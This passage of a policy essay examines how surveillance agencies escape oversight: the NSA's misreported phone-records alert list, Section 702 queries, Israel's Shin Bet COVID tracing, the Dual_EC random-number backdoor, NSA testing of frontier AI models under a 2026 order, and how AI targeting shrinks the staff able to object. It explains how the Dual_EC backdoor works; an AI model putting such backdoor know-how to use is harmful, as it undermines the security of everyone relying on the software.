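The phone-records programme is the best example of how much a court can miss even when it supervises an agency closely. Under the court's order, telephone companies sent the NSA a copy of their call records every day. The records listed which numbers had been in contact and when, but not what anyone had said. Nearly all of them concerned people whom nobody suspected of anything, so their protection depended on the rules for searching the records. An analyst could start a search from a number only if facts raised a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was linked to particular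 terrorist groups. From this "seed", the NSA could trace contacts up to three steps away. If every person called a hundred others, three steps would reach as many as a million numbers, so the choice of seed mattered a great deal.

The NSA had an older tool for deciding which records to look at first, called the alert list. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) and the sworn declaration attached to it, by the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, explain how it worked after the court's first order in May 2006:

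1. The NSA kept a list of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Some were numbers it was already monitoring under the president's own authority. Others were American numbers that analysts had connected to terrorism.
2. Software compared the whole list with the new phone records as they arrived each day.
3. If a listed foreign number had been in contact with an American one, or a listed American number with a foreign one, the software alerted the counterterrorism staff.
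4. If the listed number already met the legal standard, the software could trace its contacts through the stored records. If it did not, staff had to decide whether it met the standard before anyone could trace them.

The court's order did not allow the NSA to check numbers against Americans' phone records unless they had met the standard. On 15 January 2009 the list contained 17,835 numbers, and only 1,935 of them, about 11%, had met it. The NSA had been checking thousands of unapproved numbers against those records every day for more than two and a half years.

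The court believed otherwise because the NSA had reported in August 2006 that every foreign number on the list had met the standard, and that the domestic numbers either had the court's approval or had been in direct contact with an approved number. The NSA repeated this in every later report. Its totals were also wrong. In December 2008 it told the court that the list held 27,090 numbers, but that was the count of approved numbers in a different database.

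Alexander explained that the order restricted access to "archived data" and that NSA staff took this to mean only the database analysts searched, so they thought the incoming stream was exempt. One of the agency's lawyers had approved the procedure on that basis. The lawyer who drafted the 2006 report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was true, but nobody corrected the description. Alexander added that there was "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

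In its order of 2 March 2009, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) wrote that the NSA's reading of "archived" "strains credulity". Because the agency decided when to archive a record, that reading also let it decide when the rule applied. The court also listed other violations. In April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the records with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers in five days, without knowing which database they were using. The NSA changed its software and retrained its staff, but between December and January two analysts ran searches with another 280 unapproved numbers.

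A second automated tool had also been using unapproved numbers since May 2006. According to the Department of Justice's *Notification of Compliance Incident* (2009), the tool reported on a number's calling activity without naming the numbers that had been in contact with it, and usually ran in the background of other programs. The NSA discovered the problem on 18 February 2009, a day after the government had told the court about its efforts to fix the first one.

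The court concluded that its safeguards had "never functioned effectively" and that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with confidence whether the agency was complying. It still let the daily collection continue because the government insisted the records were vital, but it barred analysts from searching them unless a judge approved each request or someone's life was in immediate danger. In such an emergency, the government had to notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day.

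The judge, Reggie Walton, also asked whether the programme was worth having. The NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports containing 2,549 phone numbers, and the government cited three preliminary investigations that resulted from them. Walton did not consider opening a preliminary investigation very significant. The NSA regained the power to choose its own seeds that September. By 30 October the court had also allowed trained staff to share the results among themselves, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a University of Michigan archive of court cases.

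Step 2 only compared two lists of phone numbers. Engineers could have explained it to a judge in five minutes, far less time than it would take to explain how a language model ranks suspects. Yet for more than two years the court approved a procedure that did not exist, because no one who understood the whole system wrote or checked the description the court received.

### Internet collection, the leaks and the 2015 law

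In May 2011 the government told the court about a similar surprise in its Section 702 collection. Part of that collection comes from the main cables of the internet, where the NSA filters traffic for its targets' email addresses and other identifiers. The filters sometimes captured several messages as one item. When someone opened an inbox, for example, the whole page of emails could travel together, and the NSA kept them all if one mentioned a target.

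Judge John Bates had the NSA examine a sample of about 50,000 items by hand. He estimated that the agency was acquiring as many as 56,000 emails a year between people who were all in the United States, which Section 702 forbids it to target. This was a tiny share of the roughly 250 million internet communications it acquired each year. In October 2011 he ruled that the NSA's rules for handling bundled communications violated both the statute and the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. He also complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme.

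The NSA agreed to separate the riskiest bundles and delete the data after two years instead of five, and Bates approved the new rules in November. In 2016 the government reported that some analysts had been searching this data for information about Americans, which the rules forbade. The next spring the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target.

The public knew none of this until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave thousands of documents to journalists in 2013. The first document published that June was a court order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. Earlier plaintiffs had lacked proof that the government had collected their records, but Verizon's customers now had it. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law on business records had never authorised bulk collection.

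The independent Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had already taken up Walton's question about the programme's value. In 2014 it reported that it had found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

Congress ended the bulk programme with the USA Freedom Act of June 2015, which took effect that November. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to get the court's approval for each seed and could trace contacts only two steps from it. The act also required the government to publish significant court opinions or summaries of them, and it created the court's panel of outside lawyers and technologists. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records because the companies had sent some it had no right to receive, and by early 2019 it had stopped using the new system. The legal authority expired in 2020.

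### Searching for Americans under Section 702

When Americans write to foreigners whom the NSA targets under Section 702, their messages end up in its databases too. FBI agents and intelligence analysts can then search the collected messages for a particular American without a warrant. Officials call such a search a US-person query.

In 2021 the FBI ran almost 3 million of these queries, more than half of them related to foreign hackers' attempts to break into American infrastructure. The count fell to 119,383 in 2022, 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet. The 2025 rise was about a third, though ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, calls it slight. Figures for the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center stayed fairly level in 2025, but they are not comparable with the FBI's because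 those agencies count search terms instead of searches.

Much of the early decline came from a simple change to the FBI's software. Until 2021, searches in the bureau's systems included Section 702 data by default, and afterwards staff had to choose to include it. The change followed pressure from the surveillance court, which ruled in 2018 that the FBI's procedures broke the law. The court cited, among other things, a batch of searches on more than 70,000 identifiers belonging to people with access to FBI buildings and systems.

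A later opinion, released in 2023, described searches on 133 people arrested during the protests of 2020 and on some 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The searches are reminiscent of MINARET, although this time the agents were searching messages that the NSA had already collected.

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for only two years. It tightened the rules for queries and, with a few exceptions, barred the FBI from searching the data solely for evidence of a crime, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report*. The House rejected a warrant requirement in a 212–212 tie.

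Query counts also depend on what the agency calls a query. The Justice Department learned in 2024 that a filter in one FBI system let staff pick out particular people's messages without recording a query. The published figures for that period may therefore be too low.

The number of foreign targets has more than tripled from about 89,000 in 2013, and ODNI, the intelligence director's office, reported another increase for 2025. That year the court also approved a new category of collection, on drug trafficking. The NSA had stopped listening for drug dealers in 1973 because it feared this was police work.

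The two-year renewal ran out in April 2026. Congress extended it by ten days, while members of both parties held out for a requirement that the FBI get a warrant before reading Americans' messages (Guariglia (2026), in *Keep Pushing*, for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group). With still no deal, the House failed on 11 June to pass another short extension, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported. The authority lapsed the next day. One reason was that Democratic support for the law collapsed after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to lead ODNI temporarily (Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

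Collection continued because the court had approved a year of it in March and the law lets an approval run to its end. Companies must therefore still hand over data until 17 March 2027. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that in November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law.

The senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew it before the newly elected Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, takes over. Democratic senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) argues that this would bypass a majority likely to demand reform. On 18 November it was unclear whether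 the bill would include the renewal.

An expiry date gives Congress leverage because the agencies have to come back and ask for renewal. Congress would have more leverage if a lapse had immediate consequences. Instead, the agencies have had nine months to wait for a Congress they prefer, or for the current one to hurry.

### Who found the errors, and how long it took

Defenders of the agencies point out that the government reported many of these mistakes itself. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said so when he released the 2009 documents, in a statement republished by the privacy site PogoWasRight. The record largely supports him. Justice Department lawyers spotted the alert-list problem at an NSA briefing on 9 January 2009, sent an email the same day to check, and notified the court within a week. The NSA tried to repair the list, failed, and shut the process down on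 24 January. Its own review then found the second tool.

The government also argued that the harm was limited, since none of the 275 reports to the FBI had started from an unapproved number, and that the misstatements were unintentional, so nobody should be punished for contempt of court. The NSA created the post of director of compliance in 2009 and had about 300 people working on compliance by 2013. An internal audit counted 2,776 rule violations in the year to March 2012, most of them unintended. Such a careful count suggests that the agency was not trying to hide its errors.

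But the lawyers who caught the alert list worked for a different department, and the NSA's own lawyers had already approved the procedure. Internal findings also did not always reach Congress. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, did not receive the 2012 audit until the Washington Post asked her staff about it. Walton told the same newspaper that his court had to rely on the accuracy of what the government gave it and could not investigate violations on its own.

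The table shows the time from the start of each practice until someone outside the agency forced a change or helped bring one about.

| Practice | Began | How outsiders found out | Change | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying telegrams (SHAMROCK) | August 1945 | Senate investigation and press | Defense secretary ended it, May 1975 | 30 years (33 to the 1978 law) |
| Watch lists of protesters (MINARET) | October 1967 | A criminal case | NSA ended it after Justice Department objections, autumn 1973 | 6 years (11 to the 1978 law) |
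| Interception without court orders | October 2001 | New York Times | Court orders, January 2007 | 5 years |
| Bulk phone records | October 2001 | Leaks | Congress ended it, November 2015 | 14 years |
| Unapproved numbers on the alert list | May 2006 | Justice Department notice | Court restricted searches, March 2009 | Under 3 years |
| Domestic emails in internet collection | 2008 | Government notice | Court ruling, October 2011 | 3 years |
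| FBI searches for Americans | 2008 | Justice Department reviews | Court ruling, 2018; stricter law, 2024 | 10 and 16 years |

The two shortest lags come from programmes that the court was already supervising, where the government had a duty to report its own violations. Without such a duty, outsiders needed a leak, a prosecution or a full Senate investigation. This is a reason to put new tools under a standing court or inspector early, even one that understands little about them at first. It doesn't prove that supervision works quickly in general, since the court was also supervising the FBI's searches. The table leaves out any practice that nobody has discovered yet, so the true average lag is probably longer.

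No outside overseer found any of these problems by examining the NSA's systems directly. Walton's court could have learned in a day that 15,900 numbers on the alert list were unapproved if someone working for it had been able to query the list.

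## When a security agency takes on a civilian task

The NSA turned its foreign intelligence systems on Americans mostly in secret, but a security agency can also gain power openly, when a government asks it to do a civilian job. This usually starts with an urgent problem that only a security agency has the tools to handle quickly. To do the job, the agency needs new data, the staff and money to process it, and legal authority to act. Ministers then find it easier to renew the arrangement than to build a civilian replacement, and the civilian body that would normally do the work has little reason to build one.

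A security agency is more likely to take on a civilian task if it adopts AI years before a health or commerce ministry does, because it will more often be the only agency able to help in an emergency. Such transfers can be reversed, as happened in Israel during the pandemic and, less completely, in the United States after a dispute over government computers in the 1980s.

### Why Israel turned to its security service

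The Shin Bet, or Israel Security Agency, deals with terrorism, espionage and subversion inside Israel and answers to the prime minister. For nearly two decades it had been copying records from every Israeli phone company into a secret database called the Tool. According to Brookings' *How Israel's COVID-19 mass surveillance operation works*, the records show where each phone was, whom its owner called or texted and which websites the owner visited, but not what anyone said or wrote. Brookings reports in another article that the Shin Bet developed the database especially to monitor Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza.

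A 2002 law required the companies to hand over whatever records the prime minister considered necessary. But the public first learned of the Tool from a newspaper in 2020, and few senior politicians had known about it either. No court approved searches of the database, and no independent body monitored them. The Shin Bet reported on the Tool to the prime minister and the attorney general every quarter, and to a subcommittee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, once a year.

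Israel confirmed its first coronavirus case in February 2020. Health Ministry staff interviewed each patient about recent movements, but soon there were too many cases for them to keep up. Israel's Supreme Court, in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), recorded the government's account of what it tried next. The ministry looked at technology from private companies and found it inadequate, and the big international firms it approached would not help. Officials also considered the police, who could have obtained location data from the phone companies, but judged them far less capable than the Shin Bet. A voluntary phone app would have missed about half a million ultra-Orthodox Israelis who do not own smartphones, whereas the Shin Bet's tool covered every mobile phone in the country.

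The tracing worked in four steps:

1. After a positive test, the ministry gave the Shin Bet the patient's name, identity number, phone number and date of diagnosis, and sent the patient a text message saying so.
2. The Shin Bet used the Tool to reconstruct where the patient had been over the previous 14 days and to find people who had been within two metres for at least 15 minutes.
3. It sent the ministry the patient's route, along with each contact's name, identity number, phone number and date of birth, and the date and place of exposure.
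4. The ministry texted the contacts and told them to isolate at home for 14 days.

Step 2 required precise locations, but Brookings cites reports that the Tool could place a phone only to within dozens or hundreds of metres. That is probably precise enough to show which neighbourhood a suspect visited, but it cannot show whether two people shared a table or sat on opposite sides of a wall.

### What the tracing found

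Israel's State Comptroller audited the results up to 3 August 2020 in *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*. The ministry had sent the Shin Bet the details of 62,219 patients, and the Shin Bet had examined the contacts of 43,250 of them. It flagged 499,577 contacts, of whom 17,719 (3.5%) turned out to be infected, so about 28 people were sent into isolation for each infected person found. About 24% of the contacts that patients named in interviews tested positive, so interviewers isolated about four people for each infection.

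The comparison is a little unfair to the Shin Bet because patients in interviews mostly name relatives and friends, who are the most likely to be infected. When the ministry allowed for family members and duplicates, it put the Shin Bet's rate in the second round of tracing at 7.3%. The infected contacts also amounted to 28.5% of all the patients the ministry had sent to the agency. The Shin Bet estimated that it had located between 40% and 60% of the patients who were not relatives of another patient. These were people interviewers could easily have missed, such as strangers on a bus.

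Later figures are less certain. According to the Deccan Herald, the ministry told reporters that since July 2020 ordinary tracing had sent some 900,000 people into quarantine and found 63,000 infections among them, while the Tool had found 46,000. By those figures, the success rate of ordinary tracing had fallen to 7%. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank, disputed the ministry's figures and calculated that the Tool had found far fewer infections than the interviewers and had wrongly quarantined at least 100,000 people.

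The review *Best Practice Guidance for Digital Contact Tracing Apps* reports that, after the first month, officials claimed a false-positive rate of only 5%. Appeals suggest the true rate was much higher. In July 2020 about a third of the people ordered to isolate appealed, and the ministry released 54% of those who did, close to 12,000 people (The Jerusalem Post). By February 2021 more than half were appealing and about two-thirds of the appeals succeeded, so the ministry was withdrawing at least a third of its orders. People who appealed had to stay home until they got an answer.

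Haleva-Amir, in *The Technological Tracking Strategy during Covid-19*, judges the whole effort a failure, citing some 645,000 quarantine messages sent between July and September 2020 for little benefit. That seems somewhat harsh about the health benefit, since nobody knows how many infections the isolation prevented. The comptroller found that the work had also disrupted one of the Shin Bet's departments and exposed some of the agency's capabilities, and that staff had broken rules or procedures in four incidents in ways that could affect privacy. He credited the agency with keeping the data on separate servers and deleting them within 14 days.

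### How the tracing ended

The legal basis for the tracing changed several times, and at first there was none. The table follows the timeline in Cahane (2020), *Who Will Watch the Watchmen* (a study of Israeli surveillance oversight) and later accounts.

| Period | Legal basis | Approval from outside the government |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 to 16 March 2020 | None | None |
| 17 to 31 March 2020 | Emergency regulations | None |
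| 31 March to 10 June 2020 | Government decision under the 2002 law | Knesset subcommittee |
| 1 to 20 July 2020 | Three-week law | Knesset |
| 21 July 2020 to 6 July 2021 | Six-month law, extended automatically | Knesset, then a committee for at least every second order |
| Five days from late November 2021 | Emergency regulations | None |

The government first asked the Knesset subcommittee for approval on 15 March, the day before a newly elected Knesset took over. The subcommittee refused to approve the tracing without a proper discussion, so the government issued emergency regulations overnight. Three days later the Supreme Court ordered the tracing to stop on 24 March unless the new Knesset had set up committees to oversee it. The Knesset did so in time.

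The main legal dispute was over a clause in the 2002 law that let the government give the Shin Bet other tasks serving "essential national security interests", if the subcommittee agreed. Four sets of petitioners, including civil rights groups and the journalists' union, challenged its use, and most argued that it covered only security in the ordinary sense. In its April 2020 ruling, the court accepted a wider reading, but only for a severe and immediate danger to the country's people or its system of government. The epidemic had met that test in March, but the judges reasoned that urgency fades and that a government that had needed a quick decision in March could go to parliament by May. For the tracing to continue after 30 April, the Knesset had to pass a temporary law. The court also ruled that the Shin Bet could trace journalists only with their consent, to protect their sources.

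The subcommittee allowed a few more weeks for drafting, and in late May it restricted the tracing to unusual cases that interviews could not resolve. The authority expired on 10 June, reportedly because the Shin Bet's director, Nadav Argaman, wanted it to lapse. When infections rose again, he pleaded with the cabinet not to make his agency resume the tracing, but the cabinet refused.

Argaman's resistance does not fit the idea that security agencies seek more power. The pressure came from elected ministers who wanted a quick solution. The Shin Bet had little to gain from tracing bus passengers and risked exposing some of its secrets. If anyone gained discretion, it was the cabinet, which could now use a counterterrorism system on the whole population.

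The Knesset passed the temporary law on 20 July 2020 by 48 votes to 23. The government could order tracing for up to 21 days at a time if it was convinced that no suitable alternative existed, and only while there were more than 200 new cases a day. Ministers had to consider the advice of the Privacy Protection Authority, a unit of the Justice Ministry, and the Health Ministry had to promote a voluntary app. A Knesset committee could reject or shorten an order but could not narrow it. By 1 March 2021 the government had issued 12 orders, each covering all patients.

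Legislators had deliberately left out any option to extend the law beyond 20 January 2021. But the Knesset dissolved in December because it had not passed a budget, and Israel's constitutional rules extend expiring laws through an election, so the law ran until July. The Knesset committee and the attorney general both wanted a new bill instead, but the government declined to propose one. American surveillance under Section 702 has also continued past a 2026 expiry date that, like Israel's, was meant to force a new vote.

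By the time Israel's Supreme Court took up the case again, the ministry had about 3,000 interviewers, up from about 1,000 the previous summer, and some 3.6 million people had started vaccination. In its judgment of 1 March 2021, *בג"ץ 6732/20* (2021), the court noted that the privacy authority had been recommending a narrower scheme since October. The Shin Bet had also recommended one, and in December its deputy director proposed using the Tool routinely only for patients who refused interviews or named implausibly few contacts, and for all patients only when new cases exceeded 4,000 a day.

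Six of the seven judges left the law standing but restricted how the government used it (Israel's mission in Geneva, in *The legality of using surveillance technology*). Chief Justice Esther Hayut found that the cabinet had never set measurable criteria for its decisions, so the court could not tell how ministers had weighed the evidence. The ministry had reported the Tool's results sometimes as totals and sometimes as percentages, which hid any trend. From 14 March the Shin Bet could trace only patients who would not cooperate or who reported no contacts, and the government had to publish its criteria. A deputy health minister called the ruling a "crime against the health of Israelis" (The Times of Israel, in *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance to those who won't cooperate*).

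Civilian alternatives had meanwhile grown slowly. About a million people had installed the ministry's app, against a target of 1.68 million, and in one week of summer 2020 more people removed it than downloaded it. The government had told the court it would add 900 interviewers but did not, and could not explain why. Cahane also faults Knesset members for spending their effort on whether the tracing was necessary and failing to push less intrusive alternatives. Some of the interviewers were soldiers, so another security body was filling part of the gap. The soldiers each completed 4.6 investigations a day in January 2021, compared with 6.4 for the ministry's own staff (Israel's State Comptroller (2021)).

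When the omicron variant appeared in November 2021, the government tried again, issuing five-day emergency regulations limited to carriers of that variant while it prepared a bill. The comptroller objected that the earlier tracing had been inefficient (Ynet News, *Comptroller says Shin Bet phone tracking 'not efficient'*). The court upheld the regulations, but the government let them lapse, apparently because Knesset members from both camps opposed the bill (Israel Democracy Institute, *The Collapsed Bridge Loan*). Officials had used the Tool weeks earlier in an exercise simulating a new variant, so ministers evidently still regarded it as a standard option, although the Knesset no longer did.

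The court imposed its restrictions a year after the first emergency regulations, which is quick compared with most of the NSA's history. One likely reason is that every Israeli whom the Tool wrongly flagged got a text message, whereas people whose phone records the NSA searched never found out. The Israelis lost up to two weeks of work and had someone to complain to, which gave the Knesset and the comptroller a steady supply of cases and an error rate. Without the messages, the only figures would have come from the ministry and the Shin Bet.

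The ruling did not affect the Tool's original use. The Shin Bet's right to collect everyone's phone records comes from the 2002 law, which remained in force after the tracing ended.

### Who protects civilian computers in the United States

In the American case, the security agency wanted the job. In 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which gave the NSA's director a leading role in protecting government computers, including those holding sensitive but unclassified information. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a privacy group's document collection, includes a memo in which an assistant to the NSA's director wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive. By his account, it gave the director responsibility for all American information systems and removed the National Bureau of Standards from the work. The bureau, now called the National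 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards.

In October 1986 the president's national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy that broadened the definition of "sensitive" information to include economic, financial and agricultural information. His successor withdrew the policy the following March, while Congress was considering a bill to put the bureau in charge instead.

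In *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), GAO auditors told Congress that NSDD-145 already covered much of what the bill was meant to achieve. The directive and the bill both aimed to make federal computers safer, and they differed mainly in who would run the work. Congress passed the bill anyway. Congress's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) created a standards programme for federal computers within the National Bureau of Standards, which was to draw on the NSA's technical advice. The NSA kept its role in protecting military and intelligence systems.

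The law moved authority to NIST, but the NSA still had far more cryptographers, and in 1989 the two agencies signed an agreement on how to work together. GAO told Congress in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* (1989) that NIST would apply the NSA's security guidelines where they suited sensitive civilian information and would recognise the NSA's product ratings. The agreement also created a working group, with three members from each agency, that had to review NIST's security techniques before NIST made them public. EPIC regards the agreement as an attempt to give the NSA power over civilian computer security. The agreement gave the NSA at least a chance to delay what it disliked, since disagreements went to the secretaries of defense and commerce.

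A presidential directive of July 1990, NSD-42, then replaced NSDD-145 and named the NSA's director "national manager" for national security systems only. NIST (1991) told federal agencies in a bulletin that the new directive and the 1987 law had clarified the division of work. On paper, the NSA looked after national security systems and NIST looked after everything else.

### Dual_EC

The NSA still had influence over NIST's own standards, and Dual_EC shows how it could use that influence. Dual_EC is a method of generating random numbers, which encryption software needs for its secret keys. NIST included it in a 2006 standard that the NSA had been heavily involved in writing.

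The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out which number someone used was far too hard for any computer of the time. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it multiplies Q by s and releases most of the digits of the result as its random output. It also multiplies P by s and uses the result as the next secret number.

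Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can take the output sQ and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

The result is the generator's next secret number, which determines every later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each result, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. The standard listed P and Q but not where they came from.

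Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. NIST kept the method in its standard for six more years. In September 2013, citing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, newspapers reported that the NSA had written the standard and appeared to have planted the weakness. That month NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC, which it later withdrew. In 2014 NIST's outside advisers urged it to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary.

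The 1987 law worked in the sense that NIST issued the standard instead of the NSA. But an agency that cannot evaluate advice has little choice except to accept it. Israel's Health Ministry was in a stronger position by 2021 because it could compare the Shin Bet's results with those of its own interviewers.

### The NSA's authority in 2026

On 12 June 2026 President Trump replaced NSD-42 with NSPM-12, a memorandum titled *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (White House, 2026). The NSA's director remains national manager. If he sees a substantial threat, he can order the head of any agency to take "any lawful action" on its national security systems. Many civilian departments own such systems because they handle classified material, so this power extends well beyond the Pentagon.

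In other respects the memorandum limits the NSA. A 2022 directive had let the agency issue both standing and emergency orders, and NSPM-12 transfers the power to issue standing orders to the Committee on National Security Systems. The committee's members represent the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence, the president's budget office and the NSA, and a member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. The Commerce Department and CISA, the civilian cyber agency, can only send advisers. But the NSA supplies the committee's permanent staff, who may shape its decisions much as McNamara's analysts did by writing the first drafts.

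NIST's standards remain the minimum for national security systems unless the committee decides otherwise, and the NSA gains no authority over ordinary civilian computers. The 1987 division has therefore survived, but its boundary can still change. NSPM-12 requires every agency to list its national security systems, and a working group will decide which systems in civilian agencies qualify. Each system the group adds will move from civilian rules to the committee's.

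### Who decides which AI models are dangerous

Ten days before NSPM-12, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gives the NSA a say over commercial products, which the earlier directives on government computers had not clearly done. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify.

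NIST's director was among those consulted on designing the process. But the order requires the NSA's director to consult officials including the head of CISA and two White House advisers about individual models, and not NIST or its parent department. It never mentions the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. CAISI can presumably contribute through NIST's director, but it has no guaranteed role.

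The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence requirement. Developers may ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. The label could still matter a good deal, because hospitals, banks and local utilities may get early access to a covered model to look for flaws in their own systems, and the government will influence which ones do. CISA, which waited weeks longer than the NSA for Mythos, is supposed to help them get access.

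By late August the NSA was playing a key role in the testing programme. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" models and did not say which companies were taking part.

There is a good case for letting the NSA run the test. Judging whether a model's hacking abilities are dangerous takes people who know how states break into networks, and the NSA employs many of them. It also knows of software flaws and foreign hacking methods that it cannot share with staff who lack clearances. A secret test also stays useful longer, because developers cannot train their models on the questions, and it does not show attackers which abilities worry the government most.

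Dual_EC is the best argument for public testing by a civilian agency. Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness because NIST had published the method. Researchers cannot check a classified threshold in the same way. The government may choose to show a company its own assessment, but a company that disagrees with the NSA's verdict cannot show the rest of the industry why it is wrong. By contrast, when CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, outsiders could read how it had reached its conclusions and dispute those conclusions.

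The NSA also has a conflict of interest that CAISI doesn't. It attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and it could use a month's head start with a model that finds software flaws for both. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models, but it assigns no outside body to check that those limits are followed. An overseer in Congress would need access to the classified test just to learn how many models had passed.

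The two kinds of testing could be combined, with the NSA writing secret questions for a civilian tester. The civilian tester would make the decision and publish its general method, the number of models it has examined and its reasons for covering each one. Britain has moved some way in this direction, because its intelligence services got access to Mythos through the civilian AI Security Institute. The civilian tester would still need enough experts of its own to notice when the NSA's questions were badly chosen, or chosen to suit the NSA.

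Several members of Congress want to give the Commerce Department authority over advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

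Any of these bills would reverse the order's arrangement much as the 1987 law reversed NSDD-145, and could leave the same weakness. By the time a new regulator opened, the NSA would have been testing models for a year or two and would have the staff, computers and test questions. If Congress did not pay for the regulator's own experts, the regulator would probably have to borrow the NSA's.

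## What AI adds: fewer people, faster decisions and hidden reasoning

Security agencies gained power from secrecy, better records and taking on civilian tasks long before they had AI. McNamara's office used cost comparisons, and the NSA used magnetic tape. In both cases people still made the decisions, which took time, and an engineer could have explained any rule the computers followed. AI can do part of the deciding itself, in seconds, with far fewer staff, and by methods that even its designers can't fully explain.

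Much of the evidence comes from Maven, the targeting platform, which the American military has used in a major war since February 2026.

### Fewer people who can object

Governments depend on staff to carry out orders, and staff sometimes refuse, delay or tell outsiders. O'Keefe and colleagues list the reasons American officials have for resisting: the law protects them from punishment if they refuse to break it, a later president could prosecute them if they break it, and they have moral and political views of their own. An AI system has no such reasons unless someone designs it to act as if it did. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect agencies to build their AI systems to protect secrets, so officials may prefer to give those systems the most controversial work.

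The best-known measure of how many people AI can replace comes from military targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find, approve and attack practice targets. The corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had the help of more than 2,000 staff. The comparison probably overstates Maven's effect, because it compares an exercise with a real war and may count supporting staff only for the 2003 cell.

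The number of people working on an unlawful operation affects the chance that someone reports it. If each person independently has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of 2,000 people does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. With 20 people, it is about 2%. Each of the 20 would have to be about 95 times as likely to report the operation to bring the overall chance up to 86%.

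Members of a cell of 20 might be somewhat more likely to speak up, because they see the whole operation, while someone on a staff of 2,000 may see only a fragment and notice nothing wrong. An inspector can also interview all 20. But commanders can more easily choose 20 people for their loyalty than 2,000, and in a small group colleagues can more easily guess who talked. Very few people at the NSA were responsible for SHAMROCK, its secret telegram programme, and it lasted 30 years. AI lets a group that small run a larger operation.

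Evidence from the war in Iran does not yet show how far staffing has fallen. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets. He said that in Iraq and Afghanistan analysts sifted drone footage by hand and "scaling operations meant scaling people". He did not say how many people worked on targeting in Iran, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a number. The largest claimed reduction comes from Palantir, which supplies Maven. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 analysts needed six months to prepare 1,000 targets in 2003, while one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026, according to a column published by the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. That would cut the labour at least 600-fold, compared with about 100-fold in the Army's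 exercises, but Palantir has an obvious interest in the claim.

The number of people with access to Maven grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The military seems to have used the extra productivity to strike more targets rather than to cut staff. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the number of targets struck in the war's first 24 hours at more than 1,000, ten times what was possible before Maven.

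Maven has 100,000 users, but Probasco explains that it restricts what each can see according to role and clearance. A logistics officer with a login may not know why a building is on the target list. Whistleblowing depends on how many people understand a decision well enough to object to it, and outsiders don't know that number.

### Faster decisions, slower checks

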